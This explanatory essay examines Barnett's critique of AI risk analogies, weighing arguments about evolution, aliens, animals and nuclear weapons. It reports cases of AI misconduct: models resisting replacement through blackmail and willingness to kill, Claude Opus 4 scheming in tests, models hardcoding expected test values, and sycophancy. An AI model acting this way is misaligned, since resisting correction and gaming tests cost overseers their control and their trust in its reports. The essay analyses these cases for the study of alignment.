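# Matthew Barnett's critique of AI risk analogies: evolution, aliens and nuclear weapons

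## What Barnett's post claims and how its argument runs

People who fear that advanced AI could do great harm often explain the fear by comparing future AI systems to a superior alien species, a chimpanzee raised in a human home, or nuclear weapons. Some point to human evolution, which favoured whatever spread genes yet produced people who care about other things. Most of these comparisons express a worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) does not deny that this could happen, but he thinks that audiences treat the comparisons as arguments and that most of them are very weak arguments.

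Matthew Barnett wrote the post while he was a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies what drives progress in AI. He still listed Epoch as his affiliation in August 2024, in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024), but he had left by April 2025, as Dyos (2025) reported for *Fortune* in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. On 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced a start-up in *Mechanize, Inc*. It makes simulated workplaces in which AI agents can learn to do jobs, and it aims to automate the whole economy.

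### How the wording changed

Barnett first made the argument in a "quick take", a short informal note on the Effective Altruism Forum. He called the comparisons of AIs to aliens, and of how AIs would treat people to how people treat animals, "particularly egregious" and "almost completely wrong". On 14 January 2024 he published a longer version there and on LessWrong, another discussion site that hosts much of the public argument about AI risk. The longer version also discusses evolution and adds the charge that people choose their analogies selectively.

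Barnett then revised the post, mostly softening its claims. In the first version, preserved by a text-to-speech podcast, Barnett (2024), *Against most AI risk analogies*, wrote that analogies used as arguments mislead "the majority of the time". He changed this to "a large fraction of the time" and added "but not all" to the title. He had also called the analogies "generally shallow and misleading", but now writes that they "can be". Early readers quoted him as telling people to stop relying on analogies, where the current text has "largely stop". He gave more weight to the charge that analogies are chosen selectively, which he first added as an extra point beginning with "Plus" and now calls "a central issue".

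Barnett's softer wording, "large fraction" instead of "majority," is easier to defend. He doesn't count how often analogies mislead in either version, so the change looks like caution rather than a response to new evidence. But he left in place a much stronger claim, that the analogies he lists "establish almost nothing of importance" about how real AIs behave and work.

### What an argument from analogy is

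An analogy carries something known about one case, the source, over to a less known case, the target. It need not be an argument. Someone who says that AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good has only set a claim beside a familiar object, and may regret it if the listener then wants to talk about smoking. It turns into an argument when the speaker draws a further conclusion from the likeness:

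1. Governments should regulate cigarettes.
2. AI is like cigarettes in the relevant ways.
3. So governments should probably regulate AI.

In an argument from analogy, the source has feature C and the target is like the source in the relevant ways, so the target probably has C. The conclusion is only probable because the two cases always differ somewhere, and the difference may matter.

An opponent can argue that the case for regulating cigarettes may be weaker than it looks, since smokers die younger and, on some estimates, cost taxpayers less over a lifetime than people who never smoked. More often he will attack the second premise. Cigarettes are addictive and tobacco companies have a long record of lying to the public, and he can ask whether either point applies to AI. The defender then has to say which similarities count. She might answer that cigarettes and AI both impose risks to which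 people cannot meaningfully consent, and that this justifies regulation. That may well be a good answer, but it makes the comparison with cigarettes unnecessary, because she can argue directly from the kind of risk AI poses.

Barnett calls this kind of reasoning an "object-level argument". More plainly, it is direct argument from evidence or a stated mechanism about AI systems themselves. Direct argument isn't always available. Researchers expect a drug that works in rats to have some chance of working in people, even when they can't say why it works in rats. In such cases, the similarity between rats and people is evidence that nobody can yet explain, so nobody can check whether it is the right similarity to rely on.

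In a footnote, Barnett distinguishes three uses of analogy. The first is explaining a new concept, and the second is evoking a picture in someone's head. He accepts both for explaining, telling a story or conveying a feeling, but thinks they are generally bad as arguments. The third is giving an example from a reference class (the full set of cases similar to the one in question) to establish a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs across that set. He considers analogies of this third kind generally weak until someone makes them more rigorous, and generally misleading when the speaker has chosen them selectively. Making them rigorous means searching for every relevant example before working out the rate.

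The cigarette case shows what Barnett is asking for. Treated as a prediction, the claim is that governments will end up regulating AI tightly because they did so with cigarettes. But cigarettes are only one data point. To estimate the base rate, a forecaster would also have to look at leaded petrol, alcohol, sugar and every other product that turned out to be harmful, including those that governments mostly left alone.

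This scheme has a gap, though. The regulation argument in its original form doesn't depend on a rate. The argument is that one source matches the target in the respects that matter. Many serious arguments by analogy work this way, and the use of evolution in debates about AI is a clear example. In his footnote, Barnett allows for such arguments only briefly, when he says that an example might "otherwise form the basis of a model".

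### The argument in steps

Barnett doesn't number his premises. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

1. People take AI risk analogies as arguments, and speakers often intend them that way.
2. The similarities between the sources and real AI systems are shallow, so the analogies establish almost nothing important about those systems.
3. Listeners nonetheless come away with a detailed and false picture of how AI will behave, whatever the speaker intended.
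4. Speakers often choose an analogy for the image it evokes and not because it is the most natural comparison.
5. So people should largely stop relying on analogies and use direct arguments instead.

Barnett offers no survey to support his first premise and relies on readers to recognise the habit. The interview he quotes at greatest length gives the premise some support. In it, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asks the researcher Ajeya Cotra about the analogies and mental pictures that people use "in order to reason about all of these issues". People who reason with a comparison are using it as an argument, even if nobody has set it out as one.

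The third premise is why the complaint matters in practice. Barnett thinks shallow analogies mislead an audience even when the speaker adds a disclaimer. One of his examples is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that building advanced AI is "not exactly like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, but "sort of like that". In his view, the audience pictures aliens despite the hedge. He has no experiment to support this psychological claim. When a reader on LessWrong challenged him on the alien case, he conceded that he could hardly prove what goes on in other people's minds, and described what the word brought to his own.

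Barnett argues most forcefully for his fourth premise, that people choose analogies selectively. He says people worried about AI are quick to find fault with the other side's analogies, such as the idea that AI is a tool like a toaster or Google Maps. Cotra objects to the Google Maps comparison because programmers wrote code specifying what Google Maps should do, whereas nobody produces modern AI systems that way. Barnett agrees with her. He asks only that people examine their own favourite analogies as strictly, and he doubts that Cotra's comparison of AI to a young chimpanzee would fare any better.

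Chris Leong, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw no double standard in this. He pointed out that nobody has ever accepted all analogies, and that people keep the ones they find apt and reject the others. Barnett replied that selective choice was "a major element of my thesis" and asked what made the chimpanzee a more apt analogy than a golden retriever. On LessWrong he added that, as far as he could remember, readers there objected far more when he compared AIs to domesticated animals than they would to a comparison with aliens. Another commenter suggested an innocent explanation, that people have limited time and spend it rebutting bad arguments for conclusions they reject. That seems likely, but it still means that in a community where most people expect trouble from AI, the analogies that suggest trouble will go untested.

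The step to the conclusion assumes that direct arguments are available, but the post doesn't supply any about AI risk as a whole. Barnett told one critic that he hoped to present a detailed model later, and that a narrow point about analogies shouldn't have to wait for it. That is fair, because one can show that an analogy is unreliable without offering a replacement, but readers who need to form a view of AI risk will still want to know what other arguments there are.

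### Possible and plausible

Much of this depends on Barnett's distinction between what is possible and what is plausible. He says the chimpanzee comparison, one of his two main examples, works well for conveying "the logical possibility of misalignment". The other, evolution, does the same for inner misalignment, in which a trained system ends up with aims that differ from the objective its developers trained it on. But he denies that either comparison shows the outcome to be plausible.

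If a process that selects for one thing has ever produced a creature that wants another, that single case proves such an outcome is possible. It doesn't show how likely the outcome is to happen again, because one case is compatible with a rate of one in two or one in a million. Telling these rates apart requires either many more cases or an account of the mechanism that would make the outcome common.

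Barnett illustrates this by changing what AI is compared to. He replaces the chimpanzee with the golden retriever, and evolution with within-lifetime learning, which is what a brain learns from experience and reward during one life. If the new comparison is as close to AI as the old one but suggests a happier outcome, the two conflict, and a listener who has heard both knows little more about AI than before.

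Barnett's argument here depends on his assertion that the golden retriever would have been "equally valid". A defender of the chimpanzee analogy can answer by naming some respect in which AI systems resemble chimpanzees more than dogs. If she succeeds, she will have shown that the chimpanzee is the better analogy. But like the defender of the cigarette argument, she will also have found a reason about AI that can be stated and tested without the analogy, and Barnett could readily accept that. The remaining disagreement is over whether such reasons exist, and it has to be settled separately for each analogy.

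The distinction also raises some doubt about his second premise. In the original quick take he wrote that the alien and animal analogies establish almost nothing important "beyond the logical possibility" of severe misalignment. The matching sentence in the full post drops that exception, although he still grants the point elsewhere. How much the exception matters depends on the audience. Wiblin, in the interview with Cotra, describes people who think of AI as a tool and ask why something we designed to do what we want would ever "spin out of control". Proof that it could happen would tell them something new, but most LessWrong readers accepted the possibility long ago and learn nothing from an analogy that proves only this.

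Barnett's criticism removes one kind of support for expecting misalignment, but it doesn't make misalignment any less likely. He told Leong that he was not claiming AIs would necessarily be aligned by default, and that he regarded the question as uncertain.

### The ten quotations

Early in the post, Barnett gives ten quotations, which he calls a random list. The speakers range from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, to the journalist Ezra Klein and a pseudonymous writer who embraces *The Terminator*. Their analogies draw on octopuses, an engineered virus, the Coca-Cola Corporation and the sorcerer's apprentice, and serve very different purposes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, forecasts how AI progress will go and names evolution as the forecast's "central analogy". Klein's line about coders casting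 spells conveys a mood, and it is hard to say what anyone could predict from it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons appears only in this list, as a remark by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Barnett doesn't analyze it. He argues through only two comparisons, evolution and the chimpanzee, and the chimpanzee isn't among the ten. Aliens come back later as a contrast to the future he expects. He doesn't discuss the other eight individually, so his general verdict on them is persuasive only to the extent that readers find them shallow themselves.

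One commenter on LessWrong objected that the list gives quotations without their context, so a reader can't tell whether the speaker was using the comparison to make a sound point or a bad one. This is a serious objection because Barnett's own footnote allows analogies for explaining and illustrating. Several of the ten may do only that, and a sentence or two is too little to judge by. The commenter would also have preferred examples of analogies going wrong in actual use, with an argument for why each one did.

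The other ground was that all ten quotations express some kind of worry about AI, while people on every side of the question use analogies both well and badly. The post mentions the reassuring comparisons, to a toaster and to Google Maps, only as ones that worried people like to criticise. The commenter pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, later a colleague of Cotra's, had seriously made the Google Maps comparison in 2012. Barnett acknowledged this in an exchange with Leong, but replied that 2012 was before the deep learning revolution and that optimists such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson do not think of AI that way.

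He may be right about those three. But showing that the worried side chooses its analogies more selectively than the optimists do would take examples from both sides, and this list covers only one. The list also can't show that analogies mislead "a large fraction of the time", because Barnett says in a footnote that claims about rates need a search through all the relevant cases, and a critic picked these ten quotations.

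## Evolution as a model of how AI training goes wrong

Evolution is the most fully argued comparison on Barnett's list. It compares natural selection with gradient descent. Natural selection favours traits that raise inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting all its parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) to reduce its error.

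Soares set out the argument in 2022. Natural selection produced apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of their genes, because they couldn't reason about genes. Their human descendants can, but they still eat and have sex for the same reasons, and they invented condoms. Soares expects that an AI system will similarly become competent at some point far outside the situations it was trained on, but that its good behaviour won't extend as far. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

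Soares also makes an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Thinking accurately helps with almost any goal, so he argues that different kinds of training all push a system towards the same general skills, while nothing pushes it as hard towards the goals its developers intend. In his example, a fictional company trains AIs in video games to let the operators remove them, and the AIs comply. Then one of them becomes much more capable, works out that staying switched on helps it achieve its goals, whatever they are, and starts to resist. Soares may be wrong, but this is already a direct argument of the kind Barnett asks for.

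In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around the comparison. They called the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". Nobody looking at natural selection in advance, they argue, could easily have predicted that people would love ice cream or invent sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. They expect an AI's preferences to be just as hard to predict and very unlikely to match human ones. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

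1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by a single standard, genetic fitness.
2. The resulting minds want other things, such as sweet food and sex, that used to go along with fitness.
3. Once humans could remake their surroundings, they pursued those wants even where doing so no longer served fitness.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way, because both blindly adjust a system's insides until its outward behaviour scores well.
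5. So a powerful AI will probably want things that went along with good scores in training, and will pursue them in ways its developers never intended.

Most critics attack the fourth step, but the first two are open to dispute as well. *The Standard Analogy* (Davis 2024) is a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Simplicia points out that "fitness" is only a name for whatever gets selected, so a farmer who breeds cows for milk is also selecting for fitness in that sense. If one lists what early humans had to do (find food, mates and allies, and avoid disease), what people want today looks much closer to what selection trained them for. She thinks aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. That is easier to say with hindsight, and aliens who predicted a taste for sugar might still not have predicted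 sucralose.

### Separate training runs

The objection Barnett quotes comes from Quintin Pope, one of the optimists he named to Leong. Pope (2023) sets it out at more length in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In the analogy, the ancestral savannah stands for training and the modern world for deployment, when people use the finished system. But nobody learned on the savannah and then moved to the city, because every brain starts learning afresh from the rewards and surprises of its own surroundings. A prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker are two systems of the same design with different training data, so the differences between them don't show how a single trained system behaves when its circumstances change.

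Pope uses the same picture to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Other animals' learning is lost when they die. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 gets through, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. He argues that AI developers can't get a comparable jump by recovering wasted learning, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. He accepts that AI progress could still speed up sharply, for instance if AIs take over much of AI research, but the way to assess that possibility is to study AI research.

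This is convincing as an argument about speed, and the conclusion would hold even if Barnett's figures were off by a factor of a hundred. It is less complete as an argument about motives. A defender of the evolution analogy can say that selection trained the genome, which did move into a new environment with little change. The genome still gives people a taste for sugar, which was a good guide to food on the savannah but is a poor one in a supermarket.

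Critics answer that AI training has no layer corresponding to the genome. One LessWrong commenter wrote that evolution "does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds". Hyperparameters are the settings a developer fixes before training starts. Another commenter, who also doesn't find the evolution analogy useful, restated the worry in terms of learning within a lifetime. In this commenter's example, a designer called Ev wants humans to spread their genes. She gives them a general ability to learn, an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar, tests them on the savannah and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. Her choices are all sensible, yet people end up taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and playing video games indoors to satisfy their urge to explore.

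So replacing evolution with human learning doesn't remove the worry by itself. But the story depends on Ev's long absence. A designer who kept watching could have intervened when the video games appeared. Whether developers could keep correcting a very capable AI is a separate question, and the story assumes an answer.

### A small genome and a large network

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution also differs from AI training in what it can change. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, and not what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent changes every parameter in the network. Selection is therefore like designing a learning procedure and then leaving it to run, while a developer trains the network itself and should have much better control over the result.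 They think learning within a lifetime is more like gradient descent, since it also directly changes the connections that produce behaviour. For example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly come to think so too.

The lending example is weaker than it looks because it involves predicting what people will believe while they still live in the culture that taught them, whereas Soares is worried about behaviour after circumstances change.

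*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the same difference between genomes and parameters but reaches the opposite conclusion. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or around 750 megabytes, and much of that is repetitive. It had no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Selection instead produced people who often do care about honesty and their friends, which took less information to encode. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce a system that talks like a friend without being one. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

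Both sides can be right about the mechanism. Adjusting every parameter helps developers if their data and scoring can distinguish a friendly system from one that merely acts friendly. Otherwise, it only gives training more ways to produce the second kind.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay doubted that developers have finer control than evolution did. Developers can change every parameter, the commenter argued, but only through a loss function (the formula that scores the network's errors) and a standard rule for updating the parameters, and these "would easily fit into DNA". That is true of the formula and the rule, but it leaves out the data. A genome can't specify what a child will see and hear, while developers choose the text a model learns from and the answers that earn a reward. Davis's Simplicia argues that many different drives are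 compatible with feedback only about which genes survived, whereas far fewer are compatible with billions of examples of the desired output. Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* uses the example of ice cream. There was none on the savannah, so selection couldn't penalise the taste for it, but developers who notice an unwanted habit in an AI can train against it.

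One LessWrong reader thought the argument about fine control missed the point entirely. However finely gradient descent adjusts the parameters, many different sets of aims will fit the training data. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants their approval will give the same answers, and so score equally well, as long as helping earns approval. This is probably the best reply for defenders of the analogy, and it doesn't depend on evolution. But it shows only that the data don't determine the AI's aims, and training might still tend to produce good ones.

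Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives one reason to hope that training will instil the intended motives better than evolution did. Selection couldn't have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn early on, from human text, what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, which makes their motives more likely to end up using those concepts. He admits that an AI can understand honesty without caring about it, and he still thinks AI motives may turn out quite strange. He is less alarmed than Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because he thinks an AI with odd motives can be safe if it reliably refuses to go rogue. He also argues that if bad AI behaviour counts as evidence, good behaviour should too, and complains that pessimists count only the bad.

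### Breeding instead of natural selection

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for the simpler reason that developers can shape training on purpose. He prefers an analogy with animal breeding. If someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he would expect them to stay that way across the whole range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities. Because he thinks it could still break down eventually, the comparison doesn't show that AI will stay safe, but it suggests that developers would have a good deal of time to work.

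A MIRI staff member, giving his own view, replied with an analogy to tigers. Tigers are bright orange, but this hardly affects their hunting because their prey can barely tell orange from green. Selection acted on what the prey could see and left tigers conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. He argued that training likewise shapes an AI only along the dimensions that developers know to check. Dog breeders, unlike AI developers, start with a familiar animal, and they still produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

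Davis's pessimist gives worse examples. When people selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae, though they might have expected insects that bred less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. Simplicia accepts both cases and blames the breeders for not thinking about what they were rewarding. That seems fair for the hens, since bullying is an obvious way for a hen to lay more than its neighbours. It is less reassuring about AI, because developers would have to think of the equivalent of bullying before it matters.

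The staff member also argued that a vast number of internal designs would pass any given test, and that most of them are not what the developers intended. Davis, speaking for himself this time, replied that counting designs proves little. Neural networks are strongly biased towards simple functions, because many more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Pessimists therefore need to show, he argued, that the simplest function that fits the training data is dangerous.

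He also thought chapter 4 overstates how chaotic training is when it suggests that training the same AI twice might produce different preferences. In 2018 Draxler and colleagues found that one can gradually change a trained network's weights into those of a separately trained network while keeping the error low. In 2022 Moschella and colleagues found that models trained on different data form such similar representations that one model can use another's without further training. Both results make training look more orderly than the book suggests, though neither is about motives.

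The staff member agreed that the leaning towards simplicity is real and called it a cause for "marginal hope", but he didn't think it was strong enough to solve the problem. Davis is right that counting isn't enough, but a simple function can still be unsafe, and "do whatever scores well" is about as simple as an aim can be. Davis thinks the danger is serious and expects it to grow as less of an AI's ability comes from imitating human text and more from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

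### What the analogy supports on its own

In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill accepted evolution as a way to explain to a layperson that training doesn't automatically carry over to new situations, but he thought it a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. Developers can test an AI in a wide range of environments, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can also look inside it, at least partly, and train it away from wanting power. Natural selection did none of this with humans, and it strongly rewarded the urge to reproduce.

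Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had treated the analogy as the whole argument. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as using evolution, together with some examples from AI, to show that the link between a system's training and its eventual preferences is complicated and poorly understood. This implies that alignment isn't trivial and that fools shouldn't attempt it. To show that alignment is hopeless with anything like today's understanding, they need the further premises that the complications are hard to spot and hard to fix, and that some of them stay hidden until an AI has reflected on its own aims and revised them, or has built other AIs. In the book, they similarly say that their warning would apply only to fools if all the problems showed up early and had easy solutions.

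This is a better argument than the one MacAskill criticised, though another commenter doubted that many readers would find it in the book. It also moves the disagreement from evolution to how well people can find and fix complications, since MacAskill's list consists largely of ways to do that. Gillen thinks the odd behaviour of current models shows that such methods don't yet work well. Human history can't settle this, because nobody was inspecting early humans and correcting them. On Gillen's reading, the analogy supports only the modest conclusion, which is close to Barnett's concession that evolution can illustrate what is possible.

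### Testing the claim on AI systems

The central claim can be stated without mentioning evolution. Good performance in training does not determine how a system will behave in new situations, because different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. Researchers can test this by putting a trained model in a situation where those aims would lead to different actions.

A researcher could distinguish the AI that wants to help people from the one that wants their approval by having users ask about business plans that they love but that are bound to fail. If a model praised such plans more and more as training went on, Yudkowsky and Soares could claim some support, because training would be strengthening a trait that had only correlated with what the developers wanted. If a model trained on quite different questions still told users that their plans would fail, Barnett and his co-authors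 could say that the developers had got what they trained for.

Image classifiers, which sort pictures by what they show, have already failed a test of this sort. Davis's Simplicia admits that classifiers that do well on natural images can give nonsense answers on images built to fool them. But she sees progress, because when a classifier has been trained to resist such tricks, the images that still fool it also affect human perception. Carlsmith thinks a classifier with these odd weaknesses can still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike its training data.

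Simplicia's favourite example of successful training is a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock face. Researchers examined the network's internals and confirmed that it had learned a procedure for modular addition. Doomimir accepts that training data can shape behaviour here, but he denies that this shows anything about whether an AI will want what its developers hoped. He has a point, since each arithmetic problem has one right answer, which the developers knew.

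Language models are closer to the case at issue. Carlsmith thinks their good behaviour carries over fairly well, though not perfectly, to situations at least somewhat unlike their training. He expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the situations that matter most differ in important ways, and he thinks it is too early to take casual comfort from the good cases. A LessWrong commenter doubted that anyone could test the most important situation, in which an AI really could take over. Researchers could stage such an opportunity, but the AI might not believe it was real.

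## Aliens, animals and nuclear weapons

The evolution analogy comes with a proposed mechanism, so critics can dispute it step by step. People usually compare AI to aliens, animals or nuclear weapons in only a sentence or two, and how good the comparison is depends on the point they are making.

### Aliens

Russell's remark about inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves is easiest to read as a warning about control. People would rely on the obedience of something more intelligent than themselves. That worry applies to any sufficiently capable AI, wherever it came from.

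Barnett objects to the other associations of the word "alien". To him it suggests beings that evolved entirely apart from us, share none of our social and cultural concepts and, as in Hollywood films, will stop at nothing to reach some goal such as our extermination. He thinks it is an open question how far future AIs will be like this, and that we shouldn't use a comparison to settle it in advance. Existing language models are already evidence against the idea that AIs won't share our concepts, because developers train them on human writing.

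Aliens would also arrive fully formed and could manage without us, while AI develops in stages and depends on human power grids and data centres. Developers can read and change every number in an AI's network, even if they don't understand what most of them do. But AI systems do sometimes reason in inhuman ways. Reinforcement learning can produce strategies that no person would think of, and some inputs that wouldn't trouble a person make these systems fail badly.

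One LessWrong commenter defended the comparison to aliens as an admission of ignorance. People can easily imagine friendly, hostile or indifferent aliens, so the word is unlikely to give anyone a detailed but wrong model. The commenter thought today's language models were more misleading, because people see them behaving well and assume that developers can safely go on training AI with as little understanding as they have now. Barnett found it absurd that language models, which most people already call AI, could be a worse guide than beings nobody has ever met. Another commenter answered that the dangerous systems under discussion don't exist yet, and that their likeness to language models is only a hypothesis.

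The warning about overconfidence is sound, but "alien" is a poor way to say "nobody knows", since many listeners will think of films about aliens. Russell put the point more plainly in a podcast interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, when he said that we have no model for something more powerful than us yet completely under our control. He rejected parents with children and keepers with zoo animals as models.

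### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares mean something more specific by the word. They think that AIs have strange drives which happen to coincide with helpfulness under ordinary conditions. Such an AI would usually seem helpful, so they look at unusual cases. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online supplement, they list six:

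- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed in tests. It lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write malware that spreads itself.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, for instance by returning the values a test expected without solving the problem.
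- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots fed users' delusions, and some of those users became psychotic or suicidal.

The best-known case is blackmail. Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's account of the test setup. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic then tested 16 models and found the problem in other companies' models too.

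Barnett and colleagues argue that "human drives" explain all six cases better than alien ones, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. They add that the behaviour is rare. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

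Not everything on the list is rare, however, since ChatGPT's flattery came with an update to a widely used product. The argument from enhanced humans is also less comforting than it sounds. S.K., a critic who annotated the essay on LessWrong, replied that if AIs had human drives, aligning them might be no easier than stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the alien preferences a red herring, because one superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Even if Barnett and his co-authors are right that "alien" is the wrong label for AIs, that might show little about whether AIs are safe.

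S.K. also offered a better candidate for an alien drive. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. This behavior has no obvious human motive. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar example outside their six examples, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled *Minecraft* players into a small box to "protect" them.

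The Grok case is more mixed. By S.K.'s account, an xAI employee had only told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Grok's antisemitism resembled that of humans, but hardly any person would respond to that instruction by playing Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules, as evidence of what lies beneath its trained behavior. Barnett and his co-authors answer that there is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to operate in an environment where inputs are selected to make it fail, but Grok misbehaved without anyone trying to make it do so.

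A more useful explanation of the blackmail came in July 2025, when Hinton said in an interview recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) that the model had learned to blackmail by absorbing text from the internet. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now similarly attributes the behaviour mainly to text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. If so, the model was copying human stories about inhuman machines, and both sides can cite the result as support.

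But unlike either label, this explanation suggests what to change. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training older Claude models on stories of AIs behaving well helped. Training them directly on cases like the test raised their scores on that test but not on separate audits.

As the two sides use them, "alien" and "human" lead to nearly the same predictions. Both allow for an AI that is pleasant most of the time and behaves badly under pressure. The terms could be defined so that an AI with human drives should fail in ways that people do, in circumstances that tempt people, while an AI with alien drives should still fail in some ways that no person would, even after developers have dealt with the familiar vices. Under these definitions, the spirals and the *Minecraft* box are modest evidence for the alien theory, but walling players into a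 box is little evidence of whether a powerful AI would kill anyone.

Developers should worry most that a chatbot can explain, when asked, why feeding someone's delusions is harmful, and then do it anyway six hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares point this out, and the observation doesn't depend on either label. They allow that the chatbot may in some sense have lost track of what it knows, but this is still a real case of an AI knowing what good behaviour is without reliably behaving well.

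### Chimpanzees, retrievers and tiger cubs

Cotra's comparison, taken from an art podcast, was to people who raise a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming and its keepers may do everything right, but when it grows up it "could just tear off your face". She meant that good behaviour in a young, weak animal is poor evidence of how it will behave later. Leong thought this a useful answer to people who compare AI to a child and assume good parenting will be enough.

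A LessWrong commenter replied that Barnett's golden retriever is the more selective example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett answered that people don't routinely breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas gradient descent selects AIs for it.

Barnett's argument is stronger than the commenter's. The commenter's figure is roughly the chance that a species picked at random can be tamed, and developers don't pick minds at random. But Barnett doesn't mention that breeders could watch adult dogs and breed from the gentle ones, while nobody has yet been able to select AIs by how they behave when they are strong enough to overpower people. Cotra is worried about that behaviour.

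Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about dragons. If people tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew up, because the adults would still burn their owners. Barnett and his co-authors object that there are no dragons, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. They expect many stages at which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and they think developers can find and correct problems along the way. That hope is reasonable if AIs show their faults at those stages, but it fails if a system has reason to behave well until it is strong. We can't learn which to expect by comparing AIs to retrievers or dragons.

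Hinton prefers to compare AI to a tiger cub. Fortune quotes him calling this the best way to understand the situation "emotionally". He says you should worry unless you can be very sure the cub won't want to kill you when it grows up. In the July 2025 interview, he added that this cub "can already blackmail you".

Hinton's argument for the danger does not depend on the tiger analogy. Like Soares, he expects AI agents to resist being switched off because staying on helps with almost any goal, and he adds that more power would help too. When his interviewer asked about a catastrophe within 20 years, Hinton put the chance at about 20 per cent and called such figures "gut feelings". That chance is enough to justify worry, but the analogy suggests something closer to certainty, because people who keep a tiger have seen other tigers and know what it will grow into.

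Russell uses chimpanzees for a different purpose in the Aventine interview. He says they have much better short-term memories than we do, yet we could drive them to extinction and they couldn't do the same to us. So counting the tasks at which one kind of mind beats another isn't enough to compare them. This comparison is sensible because it corrects a general mistake about intelligence and doesn't depend on AIs resembling chimpanzees.

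### Nuclear weapons

The Hinton remark that Barnett lists comes from a CNN interview that aired on 3 May 2023, the week Hinton announced he had left Google. Barnett's quotation ends with "it's the same with these things taking over". BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* (2023) includes the next sentence, in which Hinton concludes that China and the United States should be able to reach an agreement because "we're all in the same boat". He was arguing that rivals have a reason to cooperate and did not claim that AI works like a bomb.

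He has repeated the point since. In PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he said that a machine takeover would threaten the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike, as global nuclear war did. MIT Sloan also quotes him saying that a takeover would be "bad for all of us".

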